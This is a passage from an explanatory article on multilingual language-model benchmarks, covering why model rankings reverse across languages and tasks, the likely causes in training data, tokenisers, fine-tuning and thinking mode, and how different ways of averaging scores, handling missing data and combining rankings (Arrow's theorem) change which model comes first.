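| Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 | Africa and South Asia against Northern Europe and South America | 3.6 to 6.1 standard errors | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 | Translation into Egyptian Arabic against nine other pairs | 16.4 points one way, up to 12.1 the other | Yes |
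| Sailor2 and Qwen2.5 7B | Southeast Asian languages against Dutch, Polish and Korean | About 10 points each way | Almost certainly |
| Clarus and Gemma 2 | Four languages against four others | 2.8 to 6.2 standard errors | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 | Translation into Chinese against other pairs | 3.1 points one way, up to 29.8 the other | Probably |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Translation against code | 2.4 standard errors in code, unknown in translation | Unsettled |
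| Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 | Puzzles against writing | 1 to 3.7 standard errors in puzzles | Unsettled |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Spanish against Chinese agent tasks | About 1 standard error if runs of a task agree | No |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Translation and code against class 0 retention | 1.1 to 2.1 standard errors in retention | No |

All the reversals that are clearly real are between languages or regions. The two unsettled reversals at the top are between task families, and they are unsettled mainly because information is missing. GPT-5.4's lead of 5.5 chrF++ points in translation from English may well be too large to be due to chance, but the study doesn't report how much the scores vary between languages.

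A reversal can also be repeatable without reflecting a difference in language skill. In English, Aya Expanse beat Gemma 2 9B by 42 points on the question-answering test. Gemma is unlikely to read English that much worse than a model of similar size. It may have lost points for long answers, because the scoring counts the words an answer shares with a short reference. The choice of metric can also determine whether a reversal appears. When Sälevä and colleagues compared Aya Expanse with the translation model TowerInstruct, the word-overlap score BLEU showed six significant differences, four favouring Tower and two favouring Aya. On the same translations, chrF++ showed ten significant differences, all favouring Tower.

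## Why does the order of models change from one task to another?

The order changes partly because multilingual tests measure different abilities, and partly because developers train their models differently. Scores on translated mathematics problems correlate almost perfectly with a model's scores on English mathematics, so they are a poor measure of how well it handles German. Experiments on small models show that the mix of training languages, the fine-tuning data and the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model) can each help some languages or subjects more than others. In frontier models, outside researchers can directly test only the effect of thinking mode, which helps far more with mathematics than with translation.

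### Translated mathematics is mostly mathematics

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, the Lost in Translation paper, also examines two tests that developers often quote. MT-AIME24 is a translated set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. INCLUDE collects exam questions from the regions where people speak each language. The paper compares how six model versions ranked on these tests, on similar English tests and in user votes on Arena. The six versions were three open model families (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B), each with and without thinking mode.

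| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 and AIME25, the next year's competition in English | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro, an English exam set | 0.83 |
| MT-AIME24 and Arena votes | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE and Arena votes | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation and Arena votes | 0.94 |

For the last row, each text was translated from English into one other language and back, instead of through a chain of four. The seven languages used were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, which all have plenty of data.

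Two unrelated rankings of six models would reach a correlation of 0.94 less than 1% of the time, so that result is unlikely to be chance. The correlation of −0.09 is much less certain, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.85 to 0.8. The study is therefore good evidence that rankings on translated mathematics track rankings on English mathematics, but weak evidence that they are unrelated to user preferences.

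The six versions also come from only three families. Thinking mode raised scores on MT-AIME24 by more than 20 percentage points, but voters did not prefer the thinking versions. This explains much of the lack of correlation, and comparing only ordinary models could give quite a different result.

An earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues, which ranked 30 models in five languages, did find that scores on the translated mathematics test MGSM correlated with Arena rankings, at 0.71 to 0.86. School science questions did about as well, at 0.74 to 0.82, while translated versions of MMLU reached only 0.30 to 0.49. The 30 models probably varied more in general ability than those in the later study, so both results can be right. Mathematics scores may predict rankings well across such a mixed group but be a poor guide to which of two versions of Qwen writes better French.

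User votes are a debatable standard. Wu and colleagues classified 10,000 requests in each of six languages, drawn from Chatbot Arena and a second collection of conversations. Writing accounted for 30% to 45% of the requests and mathematics for only 3% to 7%, so a model could become much better at competition problems without most voters noticing. For a student who wants help with such problems in Thai, MT-AIME24 is still more relevant than Arena.

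### What kinds of mistakes do the models make?

Skorobogat and colleagues also classified every mistake that Qwen3-235B made in thinking mode across 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, most were errors in logic or arithmetic, and in French, Russian and Thai all of them were. On INCLUDE, most were factual errors, including over 96% of the mistakes in Bengali and Chinese. In four other models, misunderstandings of the question rarely made up more than a quarter of the mistakes in mathematics or a tenth on INCLUDE.

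These percentages support the idea that the tests mainly measure reasoning and knowledge, but they don't prove it. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so "all mistakes" by a strong model in one language may mean only a handful. Some errors counted as wrong facts could also be language problems. A model might give the right opening date for a bridge in Dhaka when asked in English but the wrong one in Bengali. To find out, the team would have had to ask the same questions in English.

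Some models often reason in the language of the question, so the paper goes too far when it also argues that the mistakes happen in English because models nearly always reason in English. Its appendix shows that Qwen3-235B, the model whose mistakes the team analysed in most detail, reasoned entirely in the question's language on INCLUDE. MiMo-V2-Flash reasoned in the question's language between 33% and 100% of the time.

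### Culturally specific questions

A question about American law still requires knowledge of American law after it is translated into Swahili. To see how many questions depend on this kind of knowledge, Cohere had annotators review 2,850 English questions from MMLU, 50 in each of its 57 subjects. They labelled 792 of them (28%) culturally sensitive, meaning that answering them required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and about three quarters of those questions concerned the United States.

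Cohere then ranked 14 models in each language on the sensitive questions, the neutral questions and the full annotated set. Compared with the full set, there were an average of 3.4 rank changes per language on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The gap was wider in high-resource languages, with 3.3 changes on neutral questions and 6.8 on sensitive ones. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed rank.

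Some of this difference follows from how Cohere made the comparison. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking was bound to resemble the full one. The sensitive set is also smaller, which makes its rankings noisier. The changes in rank on the sensitive questions were modest, adding up to 7.3 places per language, or about half a place per model.

The bigger problem is that the two sets cover different subjects:

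| Subject area | Share of neutral questions | Share of sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 45.0% | 2.9% |
| Humanities | 10.1% | 55.8% |
| Social sciences | 19.1% | 26.3% |
| Medicine | 16.1% | 2.4% |

Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the culturally sensitive questions in French, German and Spanish. If it is relatively strong in science, it could have fallen just as far on humanities questions unrelated to any particular culture. Models from the Aya Expanse and Command R families, both made by Cohere, tended to rise. The annotators worked from the English questions alone, so this pattern doesn't suggest bias in the labels, but it is another reason to compare models within one subject, such as history. The study shows that the choice of questions reorders models in the middle of the table, but not that culture is the reason.

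### Translation faults that favour some models

Bad translations usually change models' scores more than their order, as Thellmann and colleagues found for European languages. For MGSM, *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that correcting the translations and the scoring made the gap between languages effectively disappear for the strongest systems.

A translation can also suit one model better than another. Cohere compared human and machine translations of the sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude did much better on the machine translation, while Aya Expanse 32B did about equally well on both. Cohere suspects that most of these models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. This remains a guess, because the comparison included only one low-resource language. If it is right,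 a machine-translated test would favor models trained on the same kind of text.

### What outsiders can test

It is difficult to explain a model's strengths by its training because developers of closed models rarely disclose what they trained on. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) note that among the major laboratories' reports, only the one on Llama 3 discusses how multilingual training scales, and only briefly. About 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were not English. For most other frontier models, outsiders have to reason from experiments on smaller models.

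| Possible cause | What researchers changed in experiments | Tested in frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of training languages | Which languages a model learned from, and how much of each | No |
| Tokeniser | The tokeniser alone | No |
| Fine-tuning | The training prompts, or the language of the reasoning | No |
| Thinking mode | The setting | Yes |
| Difference between reading and writing | Nothing, as the evidence compares separate tests | Only indirectly |

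### The mix of training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to find out how the loss in one language depends on everything else in the collection. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

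where N is the number of parameters, D is the effective amount of text for the language, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes.

The effective amount D has three parts: text in the language itself, text in a few helpful languages at a discount, and all remaining text at another discount. Repeated text also counts for less. If a developer has U tokens of unique text and trains on D₁ tokens by going over it several times, the formula counts

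U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D₁/U − 1))) / λ].

With λ = 1, a value chosen here for illustration, four passes over the same Hausa text are worth one pass over 1.95 times as much fresh text, and further passes can't raise that figure above two. So a developer with little Hausa text can't make up for the shortage by repeating what it has. The team saw the returns from repetition diminish in this way for Hindi and Swahili.

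The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss for language mixes that the team had held back, compared with 66% without the separate term for helpful languages. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also predicts loss for ten languages from model size, amount of data and language mix.

Covering more languages can also make a model worse in each one. When Longpre and colleagues added languages while keeping the model's size and total data fixed, the loss in each language rose, though less in larger models. With equal budgets, one developer could therefore build a model that is very good in 20 languages, while another builds one that is fairly good in 200.

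These experiments show that the mix affects how well a model predicts text in each language, but not how the order of models changes on stories or translation. The closest example is Sailor2, a Qwen model whose extra training put it ahead of the original in Javanese and behind it in Polish. M-GATE found a strong link between a language's share of the web and its average translation score. This is weaker evidence because it explains why Guarani is hard for every model, but not why one model handles it better than another.

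### Transfer between related languages

Text in one language can help a model with another. Longpre and colleagues measured this by training one model only on, say, Portuguese until it reached a certain loss, and another on equal amounts of Spanish and Portuguese until it reached the same loss in Portuguese. If the Spanish is useless, the second model needs twice as many tokens in total. The transfer score is

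2 − (tokens for the bilingual model) / (tokens for the monolingual model).

A bilingual model that needs 1.6 times as many tokens scores 0.4, which means the Spanish helped, while one that needs 2.3 times as many scores −0.3, which means the Spanish hurt.

Related languages helped each other most, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and Hebrew, surprisingly, was among them for 11. On average, though, the languages in a pair interfered slightly with each other. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual scores may be inaccurate.

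If transfer works the same way in frontier models, extra Indonesian text would also improve a model's Malay, and two models' strengths would tend to differ by region. That would fit Gemma 4 beating Qwen3.5 in South Asia but losing to it in Northern Europe. But the Northern European chain puts Finnish next to Swedish, an unrelated language, so transfer can't be the whole explanation.

### How tokenisers split words

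A tokeniser can split text only into pieces from its fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary works well for English, the tokeniser may still split other languages into many more pieces. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier research in which the number of tokens varied by a factor of 2 to 15 between languages.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces one such difference to a single rule. Before building their vocabulary, many tokenisers split text into runs of letters. In Nepali, vowels after a consonant appear as signs attached to it, and Unicode (the standard that gives every character a code) classes these signs as marks instead of letters. The word नेपाली ("Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs, so a rule that accepts only letters can cut it into up to six pieces. If the rule also accepts marks, the word can stay whole.

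The paper compares two tokenisers that differ only in this rule. The one with the letters-only rule used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word, and the one with the better rule used 1.58. The better rule increased the number of tokens for English by only about 2%. More Nepali data can't replace the better rule, because raising Nepali's share of the tokeniser's training text from 5% to 95% changed the count by just 1.7% under the letters-only rule. The letters-only rule was present in 63.3% of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

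More pieces mean higher costs and less room for text. The best direct evidence on whether they also make a model worse comes from *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* by Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026). They trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 54 tokenisers, keeping the architecture, the training collection and the number of training tokens the same. They scored each model in 31 languages by bits per byte, a form of loss that can be compared fairly between tokenisers.

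Sixteen of the 54 tokenisers ranked first in at least one language. For an average pair of languages, about 71% of tokeniser pairs kept the same order. Results varied more in languages with less training text, and every language did worse when the tokeniser's training data excluded it. Excluding Chinese raised its loss by 0.264 bits per byte, about four times the typical variation between tokenisers in that language.

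So tokenisers alone can reorder otherwise identical models, at least in how well they predict text. A good tokeniser can still serve most languages reasonably well. The one with the best overall average came no lower than 11th in any of the ten languages with the least data. Meister and colleagues found no reliable advantage from splitting text into fewer pieces. Fewer pieces let a model see more text within the same number of tokens, and once the team adjusted for this, the advantage was statistically significant in only one of four estimates.

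Meister and colleagues also tried to help languages with little data by giving them a larger share of the tokeniser's training text, but the models' losses on those languages went up. Tamil, which received the largest share, had the largest rise. They suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn how to use the additional tokens. At this size, the models performed close to chance on several tests, so it is unclear how far these results extend to translation or writing.

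### Fine-tuning

After the first stage of training, developers fine-tune a model on requests paired with good answers, or reward it for giving good answers. Much of the public data for this training is in English or translated from it. Skills such as solving an equation probably carry over to other languages fairly easily, but a model can't learn the right way to end a Japanese letter from English examples. A model fine-tuned mostly in English might therefore do well on exams in Japanese and still write unnatural emails.

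*The Art of Asking* (2025) offers some direct evidence that training prompts can change the order. It compares versions of a model trained on prompts translated from English with versions trained on prompts rewritten to sound natural, suit the local culture or be more difficult. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of regional exam questions.

| Training prompts | Business | Culture | Health | Science and mathematics |
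|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.4 | 52.4 | 32.0 | 41.0 |
| More natural | 62.7 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 43.9 |
| Culturally adapted | 53.4 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 48.2 |
| More difficult | 68.9 | 58.1 | 39.9 | 44.4 |

Difficult prompts produced much better results than culturally adapted ones in business, but slightly worse results in science and mathematics. On Global MMLU, replacing translated prompts with culturally adapted ones raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on neutral questions and 6.5 on sensitive ones. These figures come from 200 questions of each kind in English, German and Spanish, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two gains.

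The experiment varies the prompts but not the share of English. It supports the general idea that fine-tuning has uneven effects, as does the WMT26 system that got better at open-ended answers but worse at reading comprehension. Any claim about how much English-heavy fine-tuning explains GPT's or Claude's results is still an inference.

### Reading a language and writing it

A model can usually make some mistakes in reading a text and still understand it. If it knows most of the words in a Hausa question, it can often guess the rest, and a multiple-choice test supplies the possible answers. When the model writes in Hausa, it has to choose every word and ending itself. If it had a 99% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, a 100-word text would be free of mistakes only 37% of the time. This would explain why models with similar exam scores can differ widely in translation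 or writing.

The evidence is indirect. Qwen3-235B rarely misunderstood mathematics problems translated into several languages, including Swahili, but in thinking mode it passed only 0.5% of the time in the African chain of Lost in Translation. That chain also includes Hausa and Amharic, so the low pass rate may not be due to the model's Swahili. A better test would be to have a model translate the same material into and out of Swahili and have Swahili speakers check both translations.

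A model that writes a language fluently may still be poor at spotting errors in it. On M-GATE, models more often accepted faulty sentences than rejected correct ones. Burkert and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned common mistakes from ordinary text as normal usage.

### Reasoning in English

In thinking mode, a model can read a question in Bengali, work on it in English and give a short answer in Bengali. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reasoned better in English than in the language of the question, but sometimes made mistakes when translating the question into English. Mathematics and code suit this approach because most of the work comes before the final answer. Models gain less from it when writing a story, which is judged on the quality of the final text. Reasoning in English is probably one reason why rankings in translated mathematics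 resemble English rankings so closely.

Training experiments show that the language a model reasons in affects its results. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compares models rewarded for reasoning in English with models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the question. Reasoning in English gave better results on average. After multilingual training with the English reward, models reasoned in English 99.1% of the time even when questions were in languages that were not part of the training. Models trained to reason in a single language other than English used that language about half the time when questions were in a new language, and used English only 9% of the time.

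Simply telling a model to reason in another language can lower its performance. *MET* (2026) reports an average drop of 2.17 points for the small model Qwen3-4B on a test of moral reasoning. But the drop isn't inevitable. In *Think Natively* (2025), models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became more accurate and kept to their language more consistently after training that rewarded them for doing so.

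Reasoning in English can also lead a model to answer in English. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on Chinese mathematics problems. The model answered in Chinese 77.6% of the time on the easiest problems but only 13.9% of the time at the next level of difficulty. Accuracy fell much more gradually. A test that checks only the final number would not detect the change in language, while a test of language retention would rank the model very low.

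### Does thinking help with translation?

The evidence on thinking mode in translation is mixed. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four models translate from English into nine languages, with and without thinking, and scored the translations with XCOMET.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
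| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 |

All four models scored lower with thinking turned on, and DeepSeek fell from just above Command A to below it. A tester who compared only these two models could have named either one the better translator, depending on that setting. DeepSeek lost 8.9 points in Chinese, 7.6 in Korean and 6.5 in Japanese, but only 0.7 in French. A problem with its output format might explain this unevenness better than a loss of skill in Chinese.

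Other studies disagree about whether thinking helps translation. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) found almost no difference across ten languages, with a slight advantage for translating without thinking. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that thinking improved MetricX scores by 0.26 points for Gemma 4 31B and 0.39 for Qwen3-32B. Both gains are statistically significant but small. Rajaee and colleagues equate half a point on MetricX with half a minor error.

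Gains are larger in round-trip translation. Burkert and colleagues report that thinking reliably improved it on M-GATE, and in Lost in Translation the thinking version had the higher average in five of seven pairs. Some of those pairs are separately trained models, so thinking may not explain the whole difference. The studies also used different models, texts and metrics. Newer models may make better use of thinking, but no study has compared older and newer models under the same conditions.

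Rajaee and colleagues looked at the written reasoning to see why it helped so little. The models mostly went through the text one segment at a time and kept their first version, whereas in mathematics a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The team counted how often the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" appeared, as a sign that a model was considering another option. Command A averaged 1.56 per text, and the other three averaged about 0.1 or less. The measure is crude because a model can reconsider a phrase without using either word.

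Better reasoning from another model didn't reliably help. Inserting Claude's reasoning improved DeepSeek's translations but not Command A's. Training a model on a fixed sequence of steps worked better. Each training example contained a rough draft, corrections to its meaning, improvements to its style and a final version, in that order.

To build that training set, the team had Cohere's translation model revise 320,000 documents in this way. Fewer than 10% improved substantially, evidently because most first drafts left little to fix. Thinking should therefore help most where first drafts are poor. This fits the results in Lost in Translation, where thinking usually helped in the low-resource chains.

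## What is lost when the scores are averaged into one number?

An average doesn't show where each model is strong, and the resulting order can depend on small choices in how the average is calculated. In the George Mason study, a plain average puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4. Rescaling the scores to give every test the same range puts GPT-5.4 ahead, and dropping the weakest model from the rescaled table puts Claude ahead again. The order changes this easily because the two models have nearly equal averages. When one model is much stronger than another, almost any average gives the same order.

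### What developers and index makers report

Developers mostly report multilingual ability as accuracy on exam questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers multilingual performance in about two of its more than 200 pages. Its multilingual benchmarks are Global MMLU (GMMLU) and MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. Neither tests translation or open-ended writing, although Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

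Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has sections on coding, cybersecurity and science, but none on languages. Fable 5.2's scores for Yoruba and 13 other languages are on a separate documentation page. Google DeepMind's score of 88.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on multilingual exam questions combines many languages, as do Qwen's published scores for translation in 55 languages.

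Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, gives each model a single score called the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in the current version, 5.0, and their weights.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
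| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index is multilingual. Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily English-language and lists Global-MMLU-Lite, a smaller version of Global MMLU, among the additional tests that don't count towards it. Two models with the same English results would get the same index score even if one of them couldn't write Yoruba. Including a multilingual test might not change the scores much. If the test had a weight of 5%, a 20-point lead on it would add only one point to the index.

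The tests also change over time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives that model 58 points on version 4.3.2, which had ten tests. Only four of them are in version 5.0 under the same name and version number. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the newer model 65 points, presumably on version 5.0, so some of the seven-point difference may come from the new tests.

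### One table, several winners

The George Mason scores show how much the method of averaging can matter. The calculations below use five columns from Mukherjee and colleagues' table: translation in each direction, working code, and language retention in resource classes 0 and 1. They leave out the share of code that parses because it partly repeats the share that works.

The simplest method is to divide the chrF++ scores by 100, so that every score lies between 0 and 1, and take the mean:

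- GPT-5.4: (0.354 + 0.455 + 0.760 + 0.739 + 0.883) / 5 = 0.638
- Claude: (0.300 + 0.311 + 0.855 + 0.868 + 0.908) / 5 = 0.648

Claude comes first. But a chrF++ point and a percentage point of working code are different things, and nothing in the data makes them equally valuable. A common remedy is to rescale each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

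| Model | From English | Into English | Working code | Class 0 | Class 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.218 | 0.872 | 0.745 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.475 | 0.321 | 1.000 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.571 | 0.234 | 0.195 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 0.774 | 0.248 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.000 | 0.318 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.134 |

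Rescaling the columns moves GPT-5.4 into first place because it changes their weights. Scores for translation from English, where GPT-5.4 leads, span only 10 points from the worst model to the best, while the other columns span 19 to 26. After rescaling, one point in translation from English therefore counts about twice as much as one point in most other columns. Dividing each column by its standard deviation, another common method, also puts GPT-5.4 first.

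Rescaled scores depend on which other models are in the table. Qwen has by far the lowest class 1 score, 0.713. Without Qwen, the lowest is Llama's 0.864. That change lowers GPT-5.4's rescaled score in that column from 0.872 to 0.432, although GPT-5.4 still kept to the requested language 88.3% of the time. When all five columns are rescaled without Qwen, Claude leads by 0.699 to 0.640.

The average also depends on how related columns are counted. Translation has two columns and code has one, so a mean of all five gives translation twice as much weight as code. Averaging within translation, code and retention before averaging across them gives each a third of the weight. Claude then leads on both the plain and the rescaled scores.

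| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.638 | 0.648 | 0.610 | Claude |
| Rescaled | 0.745 | 0.734 | 0.600 | GPT-5.4 |
| Rescaled without Qwen | 0.640 | 0.699 | 0.533 | Claude |
| Task families first, plain | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.616 | Claude |
| Task families first, rescaled | 0.727 | 0.778 | 0.533 | Claude |
| Class 0 retention alone | 0.739 | 0.868 | 0.893 | Gemini |

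Some of these reversals are between models that the data can't separate. Claude leads the plain mean by one percentage point, but sampling error in just two columns, code and class 0 retention, gives that lead a standard error of about 1.7 points, even if all the outputs are independent. GPT-5.4's lead on the rescaled scores also depends on translation into English, the column that seems to contain a fault. Without that column, Claude leads by 0.837 to 0.682.

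Someone choosing between the two models by their average scores, which are about equal, would miss Claude's lead in working code and GPT-5.4's lead in translation.

### Two averages of the same translations

Lost in Translation, the test that sends texts through chains of languages, has two published averages for each model. Both use the same 1,600 translations, but Qwen3.5 397B and Gemma 4 31B swap second and third place depending on which average is used.

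| Average | Qwen3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Over eight types of text | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| Over eight chains of languages | 71.3 | 71.9 |

The two averages rank the models differently because the types have different numbers of texts. There are 40 informal texts and 20 science and technology abstracts. The first average gives each type one eighth of the weight, so each abstract counts twice as much as each informal text. The second average counts every text equally, which raises the informal share from 12.5% to 20%. Gemma is about 12 points better on informal texts, so this change alone explains most of the swap. Weighting the eight type scores by number of texts gives exactly 71.3 and 71.9.

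Both gaps are smaller than the error in them. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports a standard error of 1.0 for each model's average over text types, so a difference of 0.8 could easily be chance. The choice of texts matters more. On the 60 extra texts with idioms, ambiguous words and other difficulties, Qwen passed 63.5% of the time and Gemma 52.5%, a difference well beyond chance. With these texts in the main set, Qwen would have led the average over chains by 69.5 to 67.4.

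A pass rate is also a summary, and it can rank models differently from an average score. With a pass threshold of 80 out of 100, a model whose two translations both score 79 has a pass rate of zero and an average of 79, while a model whose translations score 100 and 20 has a pass rate of 50% and an average of 60. In this benchmark, however, the two measures ranked the models almost identically.

### Counting languages or counting speakers

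Any choice of weights is a judgement about what matters. Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its index to correct answers on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding invented ones, but a hospital might reverse those weights.

The hardest choice in averaging across languages is whether to give equal weight to each language, however few its speakers, or to each speaker. According to Joshi and colleagues, class 0, which includes Warlpiri, contains 88% of languages but only about 13% of speakers, while class 5, which includes English, Spanish and Japanese, contains 0.3% of languages and about a third of speakers. An average over all languages would therefore mostly reflect class 0, while an average over speakers would depend heavily on class 5. Weighting by speakers better predicts the experience of a randomly chosen person, but a model could then fail in thousands of languages with little effect on its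 score.

Most published averages cover whichever languages the benchmark happens to include. In the long-form writing test, class 0 has 14 languages and class 1 has 68. If the two classes get equal weight, each class 0 language counts almost five times as much as a class 1 language, and Claude leads GPT-5.4 in retention by 7.7 points. If all 82 languages count equally, the lead shrinks to 4.3 points.

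One way to test a ranking is to calculate how far the weights would have to change to reverse it. On the plain scale, GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 9.9 points in translation on average and trails by 9.5 in code and 7.7 in retention. If code and retention have equal weights, GPT-5.4 ranks above Claude once translation counts for more than 46% of the total. A translation agency would probably give translation that much weight, but a software company would not. Gemini has a much weaker case, because once code counts for more than about 11%, no choice of the other weights puts it above Claude.

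### Strengths that offset failures

In an ordinary average, a high score makes up for a low one. This is reasonable if a user can switch freely between tasks, but a model's skill in Thai does not help a Guarani speaker.

High scores offset low ones less in a geometric mean than in an ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so halving any one score has the same effect whether that score was high or low. Across the eight chains of Lost in Translation, Gemma and Qwen are almost level on the ordinary average, but Qwen leads by 62.8 to 55.2 on the geometric mean, mainly because Gemma's pass rate in the South American chain is very low.

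The geometric mean also changes the winner in the George Mason table, putting GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude by 0.603 to 0.575. It depends on the ratios between scores, and GPT-5.4's score for translation into English is 46% higher than Claude's, while Claude's score for working code is 12.5% higher than GPT-5.4's. Unlike the rescaled mean, it ranks these two models in the same order whether or not Qwen is included.

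Its weakness is that a single zero makes the whole result zero. The non-thinking version of Kimi K2 averaged 45.0% over the eight chains, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.3%. But Kimi passed none of the 200 texts in the South American chain and GPT-OSS passed two, so Kimi would rank below GPT-OSS because of two texts out of 1,600.

Weighted averages have a less obvious problem with balanced models. In this invented example, no model dominates another:

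| Model | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 90 |
| C | 45 | 45 |

Model C never comes first, whatever the weights. With equal weights, A and B both score 50. If Hindi counts for more, A scores above 50, and if Swahili counts for more, B does. But someone who needs a score of at least 40 in both languages can use only C. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because this person needs a minimum score in each language rather than an average.

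### Missing scores

Averages over incomplete tables can be misleading. The human evaluation at WMT25 has scores from 0 to 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14 language pairs, but for GPT-4.1 in only 13 of them. The missing pair is English–Maasai, where Gemini scored 9.8, so this low score reduces Gemini's average but not GPT-4.1's.

| Treatment of the missing score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
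| Average whatever scores each model has | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| Use only the 13 shared pairs | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Count the missing score as zero | 79.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-4.1 comes out ahead under the first method only because it has no score for the hardest pair. Comparing these two models only on the pairs where both have scores is safest, but it removes Maasai from the result. With many models, this approach may leave only a few well-resourced languages, because scores are often missing for low-resource ones. Counting a missing score as zero treats an untested model as if it had failed. A tester could also estimate the missing score from the model's other results, but the estimate would probably be least reliable for a model with an unusual pattern of scores.

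The George Mason averages have a similar problem. The translation and code scores cover up to 203 languages, while the two retention columns cover 82. A weakness in Icelandic would lower a model's translation score but couldn't affect either retention column, because Icelandic isn't in class 0 or 1.

### Arrow's theorem

If the units of different tests aren't comparable, one might combine only the rankings. This is like an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. The obvious rule is to rank one model above another if it scores higher on more tests.

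On the five George Mason columns, this nearly produces a contradiction:

- Claude beats GPT-5.4 by three columns to two, winning code and both retention columns.
- GPT-5.4 beats Gemini by three to two, winning code and both translation columns.
- Gemini and Claude win two columns each and tie in class 1, with 0.908.

If Gemini's class 1 score had been 0.909, Gemini would have beaten Claude by three to two. Claude would then rank above GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 above Gemini, and Gemini above Claude, so no model would be first.

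In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that problems of this kind have no general solution. Suppose there are at least three models and a rule combines any possible set of rankings into a single consistent one, with ties allowed. Arrow proved that the rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

1. If every test ranks A above B, the combined ranking does too.
2. The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank A against B, and not on any other model.
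3. No single test always decides the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Averaging each model's ranks always produces a ranking, but it breaks the second condition. In the George Mason table, Llama and Qwen tie with an average rank of 4.2. Removing GPT-5.4 puts Llama ahead of Qwen, although neither model's scores change.

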